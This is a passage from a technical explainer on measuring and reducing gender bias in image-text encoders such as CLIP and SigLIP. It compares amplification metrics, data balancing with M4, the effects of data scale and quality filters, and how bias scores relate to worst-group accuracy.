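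*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) uses a measure on which 1 is the boundary between amplifying and reducing bias, as it is when the model's gap is divided by the data's. That ratio would be 0.20/0.12, or 1.67, for "nurse". Ratios make changes in small gaps look large, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 triples the gap. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, returns to the signed difference between the model's gap and the data's, which is 0.08 for "nurse". It then breaks the difference down into types of error. If 20 of 100 women are nurses and a model labels 30 as nurses, it might have wrongly included 12 women and missed two who are nurses. For two groups and a few labels, the signed difference is the easiest measure to interpret, provided that the auditor publishes the rates behind it.

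### Matching the data or meeting an even target

Measures of amplification cannot show whether the training data are a good standard. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, notes that removing amplification reduces a model's bias only to the level in the training set. A model trained on data with 80% men that averages 0.8 for "man" has no amplification, but its representation bias is 0.30 against an even target.

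When the data are skewed, no model can satisfy both standards. For every group,

$$\left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[f_k]\right| + \left|\mathbb{E}[f_k] - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right| \ge \left|\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|$$

If the data has 80% men and the target is 50%, a model's distance from the target and its distance from the data must add up to at least 0.30. A model that averages 0.8 is 0.30 from the target, one that averages 0.5 is 0.30 from the data, and one that averages 0.65 is 0.15 from each. The same applies to association bias. If a model has no gap for "nurse", for example because it gives both groups 0.14, its calibration errors for the two groups must differ by 0.12.

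Equalized odds, a third standard, requires equal error rates in every group and conflicts with both of the others. Miconi proves that when true rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier with equal error rates cannot also predict a label in the same proportion to its true frequency in each group. By the formula in the last section, the gap in such a classifier's predictions equals the gap in the data times the difference between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. If the classifier is better than chance, that difference is between 0 and 1, so its gap is smaller than the gap in the data.

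Moving a model's predictions away from the patterns in its data usually lowers its measured accuracy. On a standard set of income records, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a classifier whose predictions differed by 18.6 percentage points between the sexes and were wrong 14.5% of the time. An existing correction method cut the gap to 1.0 point but raised the error rate to 16.4%. These error rates are measured against the recorded incomes, so someone who thinks those incomes reflect past discrimination may not regard all of the increase as a loss.

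Even the sign of an amplification score can depend on the standard the model is compared with. Wang and Russakovsky tested how often FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, chose "he" or "she" for various occupations. The same answers gave an amplification of 0.137 when compared with an even split, 0.037 when compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 when compared with US employment figures.

For pictures of people, a developer has to choose between these standards based on how the program will be used. A program that estimates how many men and women appear in an archive should match the data, but there may be good reason for a program that suggests pictures for a careers brochure not to match it. Developers don't face this choice with the parked car unless they count the base rate as evidence.

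## What changes the scores and what they predict

A developer who finds that a classifier leans towards men, or links "nurse" too closely with women, can correct the data and train the model again. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran the main test of this approach. They trained over 150 CLIP models, each on one billion image-text pairs from WebLI, using three versions of the data:

- **Baseline:** the original data.
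- **Balanced:** data with equal shares of perceived men and women, and no correlation between gender and occupation.
- **Proxies:** balanced data that also has no correlation between gender and 42 other things, such as "briefcase" and "computer".

The researchers trained some models on the same version of the data throughout. For others, they switched between original and corrected data after 10% or 90% of the training, to find out how quickly a model picks up or loses a bias. They used two network sizes and two embedding lengths, and trained every set-up from three random starting points.

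### How M4 balances a data set

The balancing method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the data. In the notation of the data definitions, the weights have to meet two constraints:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right| \le \epsilon_R \quad \text{for every group } k$$

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right| \le \epsilon_D \quad \text{for every group } k \text{ and label } r$$

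Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. If both are zero, the upper constraint requires group $k$ to make up its target share of the weighted data, and the lower one requires it to make up the same share of the examples with label $r$. When women's share of the nurses equals their share of the whole data set, nurses are as common among women as among everyone else, so the association bias is zero.

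A data set might have 100 women, 20 of them nurses, and 100 men, 8 of them nurses. It meets a 50% target for the share of women overall but not among nurses, 71% of whom are women. Dropping 12 of the female nurses fixes that but leaves 88 women and 100 men. Dropping 12 men who are not nurses then makes the groups equal again, with 8 nurses in each. This removes 24 of the 200 pictures in total. Balancing WebLI required removing about 10% of the examples.

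The best set of examples to keep is too hard to compute exactly, so M4 uses fractional weights and then samples according to them. The weights minimise the sum of two penalties, one for uneven weights and one for the total violation of the constraints, so M4 can still return an answer when the constraints conflict.

The same tolerance allows larger gaps for small groups. If a group has exactly its target share, its gap for a label is the quantity in the lower constraint divided by $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, apart from a small adjustment for the average weight. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore allows a gap of about 0.01 for a group with a 12% target, but about 0.1 for a group with a 1% target. A developer who cares about small groups should set a separate tolerance for each.

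Training on balanced data does not guarantee a balanced model. On the income records mentioned earlier, M4 only about halved the difference between the sexes in a classifier's predictions, to 9.1 percentage points, and raised the error rate by about one point. Presumably the other columns were still correlated with sex.

### The last data seen and the time spent on balanced data

The 2024 study presents its bias scores for CLIP in charts, and its main results are about direction:

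| Change in training | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the original data | Little change | Rises |
| Balancing gender and occupation | Falls | Falls |
| Adding proxies to the balancing | Can fall further | Higher than with balancing alone |
| Changing the order of the data | Depends heavily on the data seen last | Depends on total time spent on balanced data |

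Representation bias followed the most recent training data, even when those data made up only a tenth of the training. A short final stage on balanced data effectively reduced the bias of a model first trained on the original data, while a final stage on the original data raised the bias again. A company that downloads a balanced model and trains it further on its own pictures could therefore undo the correction without noticing.

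Association bias changed gradually and depended on how much of the training used balanced data. Whether those data came at the beginning or the end made little difference. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend starting with balanced data instead of relying on a correction at the end.

They do not explain why the two biases behave so differently. The lean on pictures without people may depend on a single direction, the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman", so a small shift in those two embeddings could change the result for every picture at once. Association bias depends on a different caption for every occupation and on how the image network represents men and women, so the model would have much more to relearn.

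A model could also lower both scores by losing the ability to tell men from women. That would be a poor solution, because the model could no longer match the captions "father" and "mother" to the right pictures. The researchers tested for this by having the models label people in FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP as "man" or "woman", and found no statistically significant difference between the three versions of the data.

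### Why proxies can help or hurt

A model may link pilots with men even when its training data has as many female pilots as male ones, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear more often with men elsewhere in the data. To deal with such indirect links, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a language model to list objects that might connect gender with an occupation. The list included "bench" for judges, "briefcase" for managers and "book" for authors.

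Their causal argument starts from the assumption that the occupation, the person's gender and the proxies all influence what is in a picture. It then goes as follows:

1. A good classifier for "pilot" relies on features that come from the occupation and not from gender, such as rows of instruments.
2. A proxy such as machinery is correlated with some of the same features.
3. If machinery is also correlated with men, those features are more common in pictures of men.
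4. The classifier therefore gives "pilot" a higher average probability for men, even though gender and occupation are uncorrelated in the data.

In a hypothetical dataset, pilots appear in 10% of both the men's and the women's pictures. Among the remaining pictures, machines appear in 30% of the men's and 10% of the women's. The model gives "pilot" a score of 0.9 for pilots, 0.2 for other people with machines, and 0 for everyone else. The average score is 0.144 for men and 0.108 for women, so the model has an association bias of 0.036 even though pilots are equally common in both groups. Making machines equally common among male and female non-pilots would remove this bias.

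The argument works only if the list of proxies is complete. Suppose that uniforms also raise the score for "pilot" to 0.2, and that they appear in 30% of the women's remaining pictures and 10% of the men's, never together with machines. The effects of the two proxies then cancel out, and both averages are 0.162. If the developer balances machines at 20% but overlooks uniforms, this creates a gap, with averages of 0.144 for men and 0.180 for women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that balancing an incomplete list can increase the dependence on gender.

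They explain the higher association bias in their own experiments differently, saying that the added constraints probably compete with the original ones. Because M4 adds up all the violations, it may allow a slightly larger correlation between gender and "nurse" if that makes the correlations between gender and many objects smaller. That would also explain why proxies did not worsen representation bias, which concerns pictures of such objects. The charts cannot distinguish this explanation from the effect of an incomplete list, but checking how well the occupation constraints held after the proxies were added would help.

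### SigLIP before and after balancing

The same researchers also trained a SigLIP model with and without balancing, on 10 billion examples in each case. The balanced version included the proxies. The table gives the results of the two-picture test of association bias described earlier:

| Test pictures | Score before | Score after | Share of pairs won by the favoured gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 69% → 65% |
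| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 69% → 67% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 64% → 60% |

The scores fell by between 12% and 28% of their original values, so most of the bias remained. The occupation with the largest gap sets the score, and that may be a different occupation after balancing. The experiment also did not test balancing only gender and occupation, without proxies. That might have worked better here, since proxies raised association bias in the CLIP models.

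**Effects on accuracy.** In the CLIP models, balancing improved image classification on average but made retrieval worse. Retrieval means finding the caption that belongs to a picture, or the picture that belongs to a caption. Both effects were statistically significant. They arose because balancing removes many pictures of people: the number of objects that an automatic detector labelled "adult" fell by about 25%. Most ImageNet pictures have no labels related to people, so a model tested on them loses little. But about 40% of the pictures in COCO, a standard retrieval test, have captions that mention people. (The true share is probably a bit lower, because the word search also counted a cat that "grooms itself" and two animals that "share a moment", which contains "mom".)

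To check this explanation, the researchers randomly dropped examples with people, without balancing anything. Classification improved and retrieval got worse, just as before. They also kept these examples but replaced words such as "gentlemen" and "she" with "people" and "the person", which largely avoided the effect on accuracy. They left a full study of this method for later. That study would need to test whether the model can still tell a father from a mother, since the method removes the words a model could learn the difference from.

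The balanced SigLIP model did not have this problem. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO pictures with a correct caption among the model's top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit better data, from which they had removed poorly matched image-text pairs, and a better architecture, SigLIP instead of CLIP. They had also trained for ten times as long, so the comparison does not show which of the three changes mattered.

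### One hundred billion examples

Wang and colleagues tested whether a skew fades as a data set grows and covers more of the world. They trained models on 100 billion unique image-text pairs, ten times as many as in the largest data sets reported before, and on random subsets of one billion and 10 billion. They did not filter the data for quality or balance it. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest data set was repeated up to 100 times. This kept the amount of training constant and changed only the variety of the data.

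The table shows how often each model preferred "Male" to "Female" for random ImageNet pictures. It also shows the average gap between women and men across the five occupation pairs introduced earlier, such as "nurse" and "doctor", calculated from the study's full results.

| Model size | "Male" preferred: 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Average occupation gap: 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
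|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (smallest) | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| L | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| H (largest) | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

More data did not reduce the preference for "Male". The rate rose slightly for the smallest model, fell slightly for the middle one and hardly changed for the largest. This is expected if all three data sets have the same skew, since a random sample of one billion pairs already estimates that skew very precisely.

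Wang and colleagues also conclude that scale does not reduce association bias, but the full results look worse than that. Averaged over the three model sizes, the gap rose from 0.26 with one billion unique examples to 0.44 with 10 billion, then stayed the same. Part of the rise may come from labels that a model almost never chose. For example, the L model trained on one billion examples preferred "librarian" to "scientist" for only 1.6% of women and 0.3% of men, so the gap had to be small. Five pairs of occupations are also a small sample. But the gap increased in all three model sizes, so the test is worth repeating with more pairs.

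**Differences in accuracy.** The one fairness benefit that Wang and colleagues report is a smaller difference in accuracy between groups of pictures. They compared homes at different income levels in Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household items, and regions of the world in GeoDE, another collection of everyday objects. The figures are the differences between the best and worst group, in percentage points:

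| Test | Model size | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, by income | B | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| | L | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| | H | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE, by region | B | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| | L | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | H | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

From 10 billion to 100 billion examples, the difference shrank in five of the six rows, but never by more than 1.2 points. On Dollar Street, the improvement from one billion to 100 billion is clear only for the smallest model.

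The difference between groups can also shrink when accuracy falls for both. On GeoDE, the B model's accuracy for Africa fell from 89.4% with one billion examples to 88.8% with 100 billion, while its accuracy for Europe fell further, from 94.1% to 93.3%. The L model's difference shrank because its accuracy rose more for Africa, from 92.0% to 93.5%, than for Europe, from 95.2% to 96.2%. The tables therefore support a small benefit from more data for regions, and very little for income.

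### A quality filter that lowered representation bias

Wang and colleagues also tested filters, which developers use to remove image-text pairs that don't match. One experiment compared three sets of five billion pairs: a random sample of English data, pairs that a CLIP model rated as good matches, and pairs that another trained classifier selected. None of them used gender balancing. The table shows representation bias, measured as deviation from 50%, after different amounts of training.

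| Data | 1 billion seen | 5 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random English sample | 33.9 | 28.2 | 36.0 | 33.5 | 31.0 |
| CLIP filter | 11.5 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 14.1 |
| Other filter | 39.3 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 40.6 | 35.5 |

The CLIP filter lowered the bias at every point, from an average of 32.5 to 18.3, while the other filter raised it to 38.2. Models trained on CLIP-filtered data could still recognise perceived gender, with an error rate of 6.4% after 30 billion examples, compared with 5.6% for models trained on the random sample. It is unclear why the CLIP filter had this effect or in which direction the remaining bias runs.

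Wang and colleagues nevertheless warn that filters can hurt fairness. They base this warning on an average of 12 error rates, which cover income groups, regions, and the recognition of gender and race, but not representation bias. The CLIP filter raised this average from 23.8% to 24.9% after training on 30 billion examples. So the same filter made the models less accurate for some groups but reduced their representation bias on pictures of objects. A developer who checked only one fairness score would miss one of these effects.

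The table also shows how unstable representation bias can be. With the CLIP filter, it fell from 26.6 to 14.1 between 20 billion and 30 billion examples, and even with the random sample it varied by almost 8 points. A difference of a few points between two published models is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than the other.

### SigLIP 2 and the effect of model size

The largest published drop in representation bias is in SigLIP 2. At size L and a resolution of 256 pixels, it fell from 35.5% for the original SigLIP to 7.3%. Tschannen and colleagues had applied the filtering techniques from the 2024 study to reduce both representation and association bias in the training data. The table shows the range of scores across resolutions and patch sizes:

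| Size | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B (86 million parameters) | 35.4–36.6% | 16.6–20.0% |
| L (303 million) | 34.8–35.5% | 6.6–7.3% |
| So400m (400 million) | 33.3–33.9% | 7.2–11.0% |
| g (1 billion) | not included | 4.9–7.9% |

The drop is far larger than the variation between checkpoints in the filtering experiment, and it appears at every model size the two families share. But balancing was not the only change. SigLIP 2 was also trained to write captions, locate objects, and fill in hidden parts of pictures, and its training data were 90% English and 10% other languages.

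The language mix is an unlikely cause. Tschannen and colleagues tested a multilingual version of the original SigLIP, which scored 37.3%, the highest in their table. The unfiltered data that Wang and colleagues used were multilingual too, and those models chose "Male" about 85% of the time. The new training objectives are harder to rule out. Balancing is still the most plausible explanation, because the CLIP experiments changed only the data and produced an effect in the same direction. A developer would have to retrain SigLIP 2 without balancing to measure how much of the drop it explains.

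**Are larger models less biased?** Tschannen and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to have less representation bias, and say that this agrees with the 2024 study. The text of that study doesn't draw this conclusion, and says only that proxies seemed particularly helpful for models with longer embeddings and more training data.

In the original SigLIP, the bias falls by about two points from size B to So400m. In the models trained by Wang and colleagues, the smallest size had the lowest average preference for "Male" (84.3%, compared with 86.7% for L and 86.1% for H). Neither difference is large relative to the variation between checkpoints.

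That leaves SigLIP 2, where the B models score two to three times as high as most of the others. But after the main training on 40 billion examples, only the B models trained on another four billion, which a program selected for how much the model could learn from them. This final stage made up about 9% of their training. In the CLIP experiments, a final stage of about that length changed representation bias substantially. If the selection disturbed the gender balance, it could explain the B models' higher scores without any effect of size.

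Among the sizes that skipped this stage, the averages show no steady trend: 6.9% for L, 8.8% for So400m and 6.4% for g. Changing only the resolution can matter as much. The So400m model with 16-pixel patches scored 7.2% at 256 pixels and 11.0% at 384. The available figures therefore do not show that a larger model will be less biased.

Tschannen and colleagues also balanced the data for association bias but published no scores for it. The 2024 results suggest that it may not have fallen by a similar amount. Balancing with proxies reduced SigLIP's association scores by less than a third, and representation bias and association bias respond differently to the same training.

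### Do the scores predict how a model treats people?

Developers build larger systems on these encoders, and no one uses those systems to classify a car as a man or a woman, so a bias score is more useful if it also predicts unequal treatment in other tasks. Tschannen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both connected their encoders to a language model and tested how well the combined system described pictures and answered questions about them. Neither team measured the bias of the combined system, so their results do not show whether an encoder with a lower bias score makes the combined system less biased.

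In all eight pairs of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models with the same size and resolution, representation bias was at least 15 points lower in SigLIP 2. The accuracy difference between income groups on Dollar Street, which is one form of unequal treatment, was also smaller each time, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points. A model can choose between "man" and "woman" much more evenly and still be about 30 points less accurate on pictures from the poorest homes. This is not surprising, since the two measures concern different groups and tasks.

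A closer test would involve gender in both. Sarridis and colleagues evaluated 194 public models, including many from the SigLIP families. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, but not representation bias or association bias. If a model is right about 95% of blonde women, 70% of blonde men, and more than 70% of every other group, its worst-group accuracy is 70%.

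The measurements used two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model has to decide whether a person's hair is blonde. Few of the blonde people are men, so a model that uses gender as a shortcut will make mistakes on blonde men. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars. The pictures are composites, so a country car may stand on a city street next to a traffic light. UrbanCars therefore tests reliance on backgrounds and nearby objects, not gender.

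Because the two studies tested some of the same models, their results can be combined:

| Model and resolution | Representation bias, SigLIP → SigLIP 2 | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 256 pixels | 35.6 → 19.4 | 86.6 → 86.7 | 61.6 → 82.4 |
| B, 384 pixels | 35.8 → 18.0 | 87.4 → 86.7 | 67.2 → 78.4 |
| L, 256 pixels | 35.5 → 7.3 | 85.9 → 85.5 | 36.8 → 34.4 |
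| L, 384 pixels | 34.8 → 6.6 | 84.3 → 85.5 | 56.8 → 38.4 |

Representation bias fell sharply in all four pairs, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA changed by no more than 1.2 points, rising in two pairs and falling in the other two. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose for the B models and fell for the L models. So in these models, a large drop in representation bias did not predict higher worst-group accuracy, even on CelebA, where gender is the shortcut.

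A plausible reason is that the captions in the CelebA test, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", do not mention gender, so the model's preference between the words "man" and "woman" need not affect the answer. Association bias, with hair colours as the labels, would probably be a better predictor because it measures whether a label's score depends on gender. None of these studies reports it for the SigLIP 2 models.

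### What predicts worst-group accuracy

Some model features predicted the results better than others. Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by number of parameters and by amount of training data, then correlated each ranking with the results. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
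|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but size did not predict how well they handled misleading backgrounds. The models in these correlations also differed in many other ways, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but its worst-group accuracy averaged 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

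The UrbanCars average is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13, and the changes were often very large. For SigLIP 2 at 256 pixels, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% at size B, 34.4% at L and 50.4% at g. The 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models, so some models count several times. The results show that a larger model is not reliably better for the worst group, but they vary too much to show that it is usually worse.

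The finding that more data helps does not necessarily conflict with the 100-billion-example study, where more data reduced neither gender bias, because the measures differ. Worst-group accuracy can rise just because a model gets better at recognising hair or cars, whereas representation bias is not scored against correct answers. The studies also covered different ranges of data. The public models were trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion examples, while Wang and colleagues started at one billion.

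Sarridis and colleagues also argue that careful selection of training data makes models more robust. Models trained on one selected set of about two billion examples averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on a similar amount of unselected web data averaged 54.1%. They attribute this difference to selection alone, but the two groups of models also differ in design, which could account for some of it.

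They also report results for models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered data set, and CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered one from the same source and of the same nominal size. Models trained on the filtered set had much higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%), but models trained on either set averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. Filtering can therefore reduce reliance on one shortcut without reducing reliance on another. Its effect also depends on the filter. In the 100-billion-example study, one of the two filters lowered representation bias and the other raised it. Developers who adopt a new filter should measure each kind of bias again, because selecting "high-quality data" can move the scores in either direction.
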